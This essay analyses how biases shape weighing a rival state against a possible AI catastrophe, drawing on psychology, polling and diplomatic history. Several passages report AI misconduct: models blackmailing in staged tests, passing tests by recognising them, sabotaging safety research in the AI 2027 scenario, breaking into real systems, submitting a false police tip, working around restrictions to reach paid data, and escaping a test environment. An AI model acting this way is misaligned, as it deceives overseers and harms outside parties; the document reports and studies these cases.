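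In this account, availability, probability neglect, outrage and short-sightedness all influenced how people weighed terrorism against climate change after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Policy did treat the two dangers differently, but we can't tell from that difference how much each cause contributed. The dangers differ in intent, but also in timing, in the cost of prevention and in who benefits from prevention. A country that defends itself against terrorism gets most of the benefit, while one that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the world.

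Ames and Fiske also conjectured, in remarks quoted in APS's *Intent to Harm*, that governments sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with what they spend on malnutrition and global warming, partly because intent makes a harm seem larger. Their experiments support the claim that intent makes a harm seem larger, but did not examine government spending.

### Is a rival state psychologically nearer?

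Gilbert's point about imminence is part of the wider idea of psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Loewenstein and Small discuss the closely related idea of proximity, and note that physical distance is only part of it. One study, for example, found that Nevadans were more upset than Californians about a US government plan to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, even though the site is closer to many of California's population centres than to Nevada's.

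Loewenstein and Small also cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When participants could only hear the victim pounding on the wall from another room, 34% defied the experimenter. When they had to hold the victim's arm onto a shock plate, 70% did. Loewenstein and Small think sympathy explains part of the difference, though participants close to the victim may also have felt more responsible or feared reprisals. The experiments are about concern for a victim, so they are only indirect evidence about fear of an attacker.

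A rival state is not nearer than AI catastrophe in every respect.

| Dimension | Rival state | AI catastrophe | Which probably feels nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Its forces could attack now | Many people picture it in the future | The rival |
| Place | Usually abroad | The system might run in a domestic data centre | Possibly the AI |
| Social connection | Foreign, but human, with familiar motives | Not human, but officials might talk to the system daily | Unclear |
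| Likelihood | Wars have happened many times | It has never happened | The rival |

The difference in time could shrink once the AI makes its offer, because the danger would begin when officials accepted, though it might still feel remote to them. Officials who feel close to a system they use every day may not feel close to a catastrophe it might cause, and familiarity could even make the catastrophe harder to believe in.

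### When extra concern is reasonable

A human enemy can justify more concern than a storm because enemies adapt and learn from how others respond. A government that leaves a weakness undefended may invite an attack on it. Suppose a storm and a border raid each cause a loss of 10, but ignoring the raid would raise the chance of an invasion by ten percentage points. If an invasion would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss from ignoring the raid is 20, so it would be correct to treat the raid as twice as bad as the storm.

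Krasnow and colleagues (2016) offer evidence that people reason roughly this way. They studied why people will spend their own money to punish someone who mistreated a stranger. They propose that people take the mistreatment as a sign of how the wrongdoer would treat them. Participants' punishment followed these inferences and changed when they had better information about how the wrongdoer would treat them personally.

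This defence can't explain why Ames and Fiske's participants gave higher estimates of damage already done, since the wrongdoer's future behaviour has no effect on a past loss. It can also lead officials to count the same thing twice. If they have already included the rival's hostility and cunning in its 20% chance of victory, they should not raise their estimate of the loss from defeat for the same reason.

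The possibility of deterring the rival is a reason to act against it, but not necessarily with the AI's help. If a stronger defence could cut the rival's chance of victory from 20% to 10%, the expected loss from refusing the AI would drop to 10 and the break-even probability to 1%. The possibility of deterrence would then be a reason not to take the risk of using the AI, provided that the government has the time and money to build the defence.

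A rival also has a record, so the evidence about it may be better as well as more vivid. Better evidence makes an estimate more reliable, but not necessarily higher. Suppose officials think the chance of AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so accepting has an expected loss of 50, the same as if they were sure of the 5%. The weaker evidence gives them a reason to investigate the AI before deciding, but not to discount the danger. A record can also mislead, because an enemy may adapt.

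### Telling bias from good judgement

One test is whether officials' concern about a rival changes with the evidence. Suppose they count the rival's victory as a loss of 100 and an AI catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and would accept a 1.5% risk of catastrophe when the rival has a 20% chance of winning. If reliable intelligence then halves that chance, the expected loss from refusing the risk falls from 20 to 10, below the expected loss of 15 from accepting it, so they should refuse. Officials who believe the intelligence but still accept the risk, with no other new reason, are probably responding to something other than the danger the rival poses.

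*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* tested whether people punish others even when doing so has no practical benefit. Participants could pay to punish a player who had returned too little of the money another player had entrusted to them. The punishment was either open or hidden from the punished player, and a hidden punishment can't deter anyone. Participants punished more often and more heavily when the punishment was open, which suggests they wanted to deter. But even when it was hidden, they punished unfair players more often than fair ones, so a desire for revenge seems to have played a part too.

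A third approach is to change only the cause and keep the damage and probability the same, much as Ames and Fiske did with the chief executive. If people's estimates of the damage still differ, the difference is hard to defend.

Some observations fit both explanations. In a radio interview, KSJD's *Why climate change threats don't trigger an immediate response from human brains* (2019), Gilbert agreed that farmers with ruined crops had become concerned about climate change. The theory predicts this, but ruined crops are also evidence of danger, so anyone reasoning well would become concerned too.

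Passing the first test doesn't prove that officials have the right level of concern. Officials might put the rival's chance at 60% when it is really 20%. If they halve their estimate when the true chance halves, they have responded properly to the news, but their estimate is still three times the true chance.

### Is a misaligned AI an enemy or a faulty tool?

Unlike climate change, a misaligned AI would have aims. It might conceal its plans and adapt to attempts to stop it, as a hostile state might. If people respond to intent wherever they find it, they might exaggerate the harm from the rival and the AI equally, which would leave the break-even probability at 2%.

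Whether people would give a human rival more weight than a misaligned AI depends on whether they see the AI as an adversary. The experiments on intent described here had human wrongdoers. Blame is central to Ames and Fiske's explanation, and people might not blame a machine even if they believed it had aims. Harm that the AI caused as a by-product of its aims would also be neither an attack nor an ordinary accident.

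There are only hints about whether people see a misaligned AI as an enemy or as an impersonal danger. Journalists' frequent references to the *Terminator* films suggest that the image of a hostile machine is familiar. But officials who dismiss that image as science fiction may treat a real system's misbehaviour as a fault. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's apparent sabotage of safety research could also have looked like a bug. A better test would describe the same loss to different groups, attributing it to a foreign government, an AI acting deliberately, or an AI with a software fault, and ask each group how large the loss was.

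The difference between a faulty tool and an adversary affects how a group should interpret test results, as well as how strongly people feel about the danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned, that a misaligned AI would certainly cause a catastrophe if the group accepted its help, and that an aligned AI always passes the group's tests. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned systems, as they might with ordinary faults, a pass lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 0.5%, and the group should accept. If a misaligned AI can recognise the tests and behave well during them, they might catch only 30%. The chance of catastrophe after a pass would then be about 3.6%, and the group should refuse.

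## Could AI be the more frightening danger?

People can fear a danger more because it is strange and beyond their control. Nuclear power is the classic example. If people fear AI for the same reasons, officials might exaggerate the danger of an AI catastrophe and refuse help they should accept.

### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied such fears with a method that psychologists call the psychometric paradigm. They asked people to rate many hazards on a series of scales, such as how voluntary, controllable, familiar and deadly each one was. Many of the scales moved together. Hazards that scored as uncontrollable, for example, also tended to score as catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such groups of scales, reduced most of the differences between hazards to two factors:

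- Dread risk is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and potentially catastrophic.
- Unknown risk is high when a hazard seems new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

In one early study of 30 hazards, people's judgements of overall risk closely followed their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to kill. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people dreaded them far less.

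Fear of this kind can differ sharply from expert opinion. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes a comparison of public and expert views by the US Environmental Protection Agency in the late 1980s. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and nuclear accidents, but the agency's experts thought none of the five deserved high concern. The public ranked indoor radon among the lowest risks, while the experts ranked it high.

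Slovic thought ordinary people had a "rival rationality" because they cared about more than numbers of deaths. Sunstein answered that ordinary people mostly had the facts wrong. Some of the dread of an AI catastrophe could be reasonable, because a disaster that nobody can stop or reverse may be worse than one that does the same initial damage but can be contained. That is a reason to count the harm as larger, but being new and mysterious doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

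AI seems to belong near nuclear power on Slovic's two factors. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but this was a starting assumption of the study, not a result.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on nine scales. Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. But when asked how risky each hazard was overall, the workers rated generative AI and internet browsing lowest. They thought malware and identity theft were much more dangerous, although they understood them better.

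The study also found that the more workers dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, while how unknown the hazard seemed made little difference. This weakens the case that people will overweight AI compared with a rival. An invasion would be deadly, involuntary and hard to control, so a hostile state should score high on dread too. The state would differ from AI mainly on the unknown factor, which hardly affected the workers' judgements.

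That comparison is an inference, because the workers rated neither a hostile state nor misaligned AI. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI for them as systems like ChatGPT that produce text, images and video. The two factors, dread and unknown risk, may also not be stable from one hazard to the next. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, a study of American views of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, the usual nine ratings did not always divide into those two factors.

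### When the danger offers help

People gain nothing from nuclear waste, but even an AI they distrusted would offer them a way to defeat a rival. People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe, a habit known as the affect heuristic, although a very useful technology can also be very dangerous.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this with about 210 students in Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read about only one of high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from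 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the changes in risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.75, which makes the effect look more dependable than it was for individuals. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, in the opposite direction in 23%, and stayed the same in the rest.

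Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table shows how people changed their rating of the quality that their text did not discuss.

| What people read | Rating the text did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
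| The risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who read about low benefits did not come to see the technology as riskier. The replication is strong evidence that reading about a technology's benefits can make it seem less risky. However, Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed feelings to be the cause, and that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

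The habit of judging something less risky because it seems more beneficial is especially misleading when an AI is expected to defeat an enemy. A system able to beat a hostile army would have to be very capable, and greater capability makes a misaligned system more dangerous. The risk would therefore rise with the benefit, even as officials came to see the system as safer.

Suppose the AI's help carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, with the losses and the rival's chance of victory as in the base case. The expected loss is 30 from accepting and 20 from refusing, so the group should refuse. If the promise of victory makes the danger seem half as likely, officials will put the expected loss from accepting at 15 and accept. They would be counting the benefit twice, once as an end to the threat from the rival and once as a reason to think the AI safe. The halving is invented for illustration, because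 a change of 0.62 on a rating scale doesn't translate into a probability.

Alarm could mislead officials too. In the replication, reading about high risks lowered people's ratings of benefits by a full point, the largest of the four effects. Officials who had just read about an AI's sabotage might start to doubt that it could defeat the rival, and so undervalue its help, even though a system clever enough to sabotage research secretly might also be good at planning a war.

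Perceived benefits may still carry more weight than perceived risks in people's overall judgement of AI. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which people tended to see AI as risky and of limited benefit. Yet perceived benefit predicted their overall judgement of an application's value much better than perceived risk did. The survey did not ask about a war, where the benefit would be far larger.

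Finucane and colleagues based their finding about time pressure on an experiment in which 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities. About half of the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation between students' ratings of risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across items for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without) and only borderline significant. Efendic and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so the evidence on time pressure is weaker than the evidence on benefits.

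### Is an AI catastrophe still hard to picture?

A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI has no precedent, but people now have much more than old films to help them imagine one. The scenario *AI 2027* includes dates, company memos and named systems. US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read it. Such detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, as the conjunction fallacy suggests. But the scenario also describes a Chinese competitor two months behind, so it may make both misalignment and the rival easier to picture.

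Researchers also stage examples. Anthropic describes case studies in which AI agents alter records, hide a change to computer code or coach a human to act for them, and presents these as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". In earlier tests, leading models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Anthropic now thinks fiction contributed to that behaviour. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail to internet text in the training data that portrayed AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If so, stories about hostile machines may predict how real systems behave better than critics of those stories assume, because the systems learned from them.

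Some examples were not staged. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. SecurityWeek reported that the scan had missed a batch of transcripts, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal safeguards against hacking, so the break-ins are weaker evidence of misalignment than they might seem.

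In October Anthropic described other unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. The model's instructions forbade destructive submissions but not filling in forms.

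The tip did little direct damage, because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

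The false murder tip is the most vivid of these cases, but probably not the most informative. The system was following vague instructions to do something on each page, so a careless system with no unintended aims could have sent the tip. Getting around a restriction is less dramatic but more worrying, because it suggests that the system will put finishing a task above the limits people set.

Even a harmless incident can be good evidence that a system is dangerous. Suppose officials put the chance of catastrophe from a system at 1%, below the break-even probability of 2%, and then learn that it has evaded a restriction in a test. If dangerous systems do this 60% of the time and safe ones 20% of the time, the chance rises to about 2.9%, and officials should refuse the system's help. If safe systems do it as often as dangerous ones, the incident should not change their estimate, however alarming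 it sounds.

A response that looks out of proportion to the damage is therefore not always an overreaction. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked in *The Social Amplification of Risk* why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. Slovic, a coauthor of that paper, argued elsewhere that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. People inside the industry seem to have treated the AI incidents this way. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or paused some training, though neither is stopping.

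### Have the incidents changed public opinion?

The most direct evidence comes from two rounds of focus groups that Engagious, a US research firm, ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

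For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other films, though the script had encouraged this by including an admission that AI risk sounded like Hollywood.

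The result fits the idea that people take a danger more seriously once they have a concrete example of it. But Engagious does not report the size of its groups or any estimates of probability. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. It was looking for messages that build support for regulation, which gave it a reason to notice persuasion. It also recorded reactions only on the day. Sunstein notes that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade, and the same could happen with concern after an AI incident.

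Broader surveys show less change in opinion. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that US adults saw both risks and benefits in AI, with trends similar to those in its 2022 survey. The results came out in July 2026, but the responses were collected in October of an earlier year, so they can't show whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed anyone's mind.

Other evidence suggests that in 2025 most people feared catastrophe from AI less than its other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. It also notes that the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but ranks AI low compared with other issues. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were likewise much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The public was more alarmed than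 experts about nuclear waste, whereas many researchers see a substantial risk of AI catastrophe that most of the public does not rank among its main worries.

### Is concern about extinction itself a bias?

Some critics think that people who fear extinction from AI are the ones neglecting probability. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people are bad at judging small probabilities and instead play out scenarios in their minds, so they may worry as much about a science-fiction plot as about a real hazard. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the fear of AI a moral panic.

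A related charge is that the fear is an availability cascade, a term Timur Kuran and Sunstein introduced in 1999 for a belief that spreads because people keep repeating it. In Sunstein's account, people who find a risk vivid talk about it, which makes it vivid to others, who then talk about it too. Neither his 2001 paper nor his work with Kuran was about AI, but the same thing could plausibly happen among AI researchers. If many of them took their estimates from the same few colleagues, a survey of thousands would contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

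But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so a fear that spread this way may still be right. A government's fear of its rival could also spread this way, as officials repeat one another's warnings. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky cautions against using psychology to dismiss an opponent's claim without first showing that it is mistaken. That advice applies equally to people who accuse sceptics of being unable to imagine a catastrophe.

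The accusation of probability neglect is easier to test. Someone who would refuse the AI's help at a 5% chance of catastrophe and accept it at 0.1% is taking probability into account, even if 5% turns out to be a large overestimate, but someone who says that any chance of extinction is unacceptable may be neglecting it. Yudkowsky has also objected to comparing concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous payoff outweighs a tiny probability. He thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, and the surveys of researchers support him on that point.

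The critics have a stronger argument when the assumed loss is enormous. If a group rates the loss from extinction at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, because extinction would also prevent all future lives, the break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.002%. The group is still considering probability, but its decision now depends on distinguishing a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. Advocates of accepting the help could likewise assign an enormous loss to defeat by describing it as permanent tyranny.

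Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory to work from. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to accept the AI's help, since a group that accepts in order to reduce its expected loss is also relying on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe is below break-even. If an estimate of 5% is unreliable, the true chance could be 0.1% or 20%.

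### AI in general and the system making the offer

Most of this evidence concerns AI as a whole, while a government would have to judge one system. A person can fear AI in general and still trust a particular system. Workers in Carbone and colleagues' study saw generative AI as dreadful and unknown but rated it less risky than phishing, perhaps because many of them used it.

Contact with a system can both raise and lower concern. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), people who thought a decision-support AI was more humanlike rated it slightly riskier, but they also trusted it more, and people with more trust saw less risk. These are small correlations, but they suggest that an AI that talked to officials every day could win their trust, even if the idea of humanlike machines made them uneasy.

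People can also distrust a particular system for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* cites research on algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on algorithms for decisions) in medicine and finance. A general might reject an AI's battle plan because it seemed likely to fail, without considering whether the AI was misaligned. This refusal would look like caution in a survey, but we couldn't infer from it how the general weighed the risk of catastrophe.

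General fear of AI can also lead officials to refuse help they should accept. Suppose they take the 15% risk in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which concerns superintelligence, and apply it to a much more limited system whose own tests and design suggest a risk of 0.5%. They would refuse, although accepting has an expected loss of only 5, against 20 for refusing. Officials who felt comfortable with AI might make the opposite mistake with a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. If its apparent sabotage pointed to a 5% risk but years of using harmless assistants led them to assume 0.5%, they would accept help they should refuse.

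## Do political leaders and intelligence services judge threats this way?

Most of the experiments so far tested students or online volunteers, who chose between imaginary drugs, prizes and penalties. Political leaders have advisers, secret reports and years of practice, and their mistakes can kill people. Vivid information influences them too, but in some well-documented cases it made a rival seem less dangerous.

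### Personal impressions and counted weapons

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), studied how governments work out an adversary's long-term plans. One theory is that they judge by its military strength. Another is that they judge by actions that demand a large sacrifice, such as invading a country or withdrawing from one, because a state is unlikely to take them just to mislead others. Yarhi-Milo's own theory, the selective attention thesis, argues that leaders give most weight to evidence that fits their existing beliefs and to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence services rely on what they have the staff and methods to count, mostly troops and weapons.

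She tested the three theories on British views of Nazi Germany and on American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that, despite the ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, this was "a man who could be relied upon". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia and broke assurances he had given Chamberlain in person.

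Reagan's impressions served him better. He had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but by 1988 he said the description belonged to another era. He attributed the change partly to his friendship with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. Gorbachev had also taken steps that might have persuaded someone who had never met him, such as starting to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan, so it is hard to tell how much the friendship mattered. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, knew about the same steps and never changed his view. He had spent less time with Soviet leaders, but he had also been more hawkish from the start.

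Carter's good impression of Leonid Brezhnev made a later hostile act seem worse. He believed they had reached an understanding at a summit in June 1979, and he took the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan six months later partly as a personal betrayal. He concluded that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives.

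The intelligence services paid little attention to personal impressions, but they also made mistakes by relying on counts. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. In the 1980s American agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which led them to overstate Soviet hostility. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they were still warning that the Soviet Union and its allies might launch an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

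An intelligence service that judges threats by what it can count would have plenty to report about a rival's missiles and much less about an AI's aims. It could therefore give the rival more weight even if nobody found the missiles vivid. A leader who relies on personal impressions could do the same after talking to a misaligned AI and finding it reassuring, as Chamberlain found Hitler.

Yarhi-Milo's cases all involve Western democracies judging undemocratic adversaries, but Soviet leaders seem to have behaved similarly. According to Reviews in History's *The Image of the Enemy*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff found that they often relied on personal impressions and dismissed the KGB's harsh view of the United States. The evidence about British intelligence is weaker than the rest, because the Foreign Office, not the chiefs of staff, was responsible for judging Germany's political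 aims.

### Mearsheimer and Rosato's objection

Some scholars doubt that such habits have much effect on what states do. *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2023) is an exchange of letters in which the three disagree about how often foreign policy is rational. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato call a state's decision rational if its leaders rely on credible theories of world politics and debate the options vigorously. They examined ten decisions that people often call irrational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and concluded that all ten met this standard. They found only four other decisions that did not. They also complained that political psychologists rely on anecdotes and on experiments with trivial stakes.

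Yarhi-Milo replied that debate can strengthen a bias everyone in the room shares, and outsiders can rarely tell a real debate from a staged one. Days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him.

Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard can't settle whether leaders neglect probability, because a cabinet could meet it by debating a credible theory for weeks without asking how likely defeat was. But their account of 1938 weakens one of Yarhi-Milo's cases. They argue that Britain appeased Hitler because the cabinet had already run down the army and left it unfit for a war on the continent. If so, Chamberlain might have made the same concessions without trusting Hitler. Yarhi-Milo's article concerns what leaders believe about an adversary and leaves the effect on policy to her separate book, so the article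 is good evidence about what catches leaders' attention but weaker evidence about what they do as a result.

### Do common biases favour hawks?

Chamberlain trusted a rival too much, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon think leaders more often trust rivals too little. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) reviewed the biases that psychologists had recently discovered and concluded that, "almost without exception", they favour hawkish decisions in a conflict. *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making* (Renshon and Kahneman, 2017) defines "hawkish" as inclined to suspicion, hostility and aggression, and reluctant to trust or cooperate when a settlement is possible.

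One of their examples is overconfidence. Econlib (2015) quotes their description of a war game in which players first ranked themselves against the other players, then chose in each of six rounds among options that included negotiating, surrendering and fighting. The researchers found a link between overconfidence and war.

Counting biases is a crude way to find out whether they favour trust or suspicion overall, because one strong bias towards trust could outweigh several weak ones towards suspicion. The list also depends on which biases psychologists happened to study. It is also unclear how a hawkish bias would affect someone's response to an offer from a distrusted AI, because a person prone to suspicion might distrust the AI as much as the rival.

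Two of the biases are easier to apply. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, could lead officials to reject a rival's offer to halt AI development on both sides, even though a halt might have spared them the choice between losing to the rival and risking a misaligned AI. The other is a willingness to gamble to avoid a loss. Officials who saw their country as already in decline might prefer a risky AI to a slow defeat, even if the expected loss from the AI were larger.

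*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct these two biases and a third, the tendency to assume that others act on purpose. Online participants made foreign policy decisions either alone or in groups. The groups were about as biased as individuals, diverse groups did no better than uniform ones, and changing how a group was organised made little difference. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea".

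Real cabinets differ from groups of strangers, especially in experience. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) examines how the balance of experience between presidents and their advisers affects decisions in war, and notes that experience can have bad psychological effects as well as good ones. Political psychologists can also answer Mearsheimer and Rosato's charge about anecdotes with experiments on politicians themselves. Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Renshon surveyed 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament about which signals they would believe in a crisis. Their answers varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer's 2022 review of experiments run on both elites and the public, found that the two groups mostly responded similarly.

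Given these studies, it is risky to assume that officials lack a bias found in students. But the studies did not test probability neglect, and no survey can recreate the pressure of a real decision.

Analysts may also give leaders no probability to neglect. The CIA's review of *War and Chance*, a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, describes his complaint that the official lists of words that American agencies use for probabilities encourage analysts to stay vague.

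### The one percent doctrine

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued for deliberately setting probability aside. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind described a discussion that November about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

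Taken literally, this is deliberate probability neglect. Suppose a nuclear attack would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 10, so a government should accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent the attack. A government that treated the attack as certain would accept a loss of up to 1,000.

Defenders can rightly answer that extreme stakes make it sensible to act on small chances. But the calculation already includes the stakes, which are why a 1% chance carries so much weight. They don't justify multiplying that weight by another hundred, as if the attack were certain. A better defence is that nobody could tell whether the chance was 1% or 10%, and that the attack might have come before there was proof.

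The rule of treating a small chance of disaster as a certainty does little harm when the response takes little effort and carries little risk. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, flew to Pakistan to press its president to act, which would have been worthwhile even if the chance of disaster had been 1% or much less. But a war creates small chances of new disasters, and anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to treat those as certain too. Officials deciding whether to accept help from an AI they distrust would face the same problem, because the rule supports accepting that help only if they apply it to the rival and not to the AI.

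The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which people often connect with the doctrine, is a poor example of probability neglect. Officials who were wrongly sure that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction had misjudged a probability, but hadn't necessarily neglected it. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had them. Yarhi-Milo argues that President Bush's advisers failed to consider other explanations for Saddam's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. She also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noted that intelligence analysts did try to see the world as Saddam saw it, and so believed that he had strong reasons to want the weapons.

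Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that governments neglect probability partly because they respond to a public that does. Sunstein adds that terrorists seem to understand the public's neglect of probability and use it to spread fear out of proportion to the harm they can do. Officials may also overreact because of what Zeckhauser and Sunstein call an "action bias", which is strongest when people can get credit for acting. A Slate essayist praises a RAND Corporation researcher for calmly explaining how unlikely a terrorist attack was, and writes that politicians and security officials have hardly ever done the same.

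But large budgets alone don't prove that officials neglected the odds. A minister who knows an attack is very unlikely might still pay for airport guards because voters demand them. The spending might also have helped keep attacks rare.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for accepting a new kind of danger to defeat a vivid enemy. Many of its scientists had fled the Nazis and feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They had good reason, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938.

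American leaders had little idea how likely a German bomb was. According to HistoryNet, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt in March 1942 that the bomb would apparently be more powerful than expected and need less uranium. He also told Roosevelt that the two countries might be in a race, but that he had no indication of the enemy's progress. Early that year, the German army had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

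British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale atomic bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. In November 1944, an American mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because of scientific curiosity, and others because they hoped the bomb would save lives in the war with Japan. He also recalled hearing Groves say, months before he left, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

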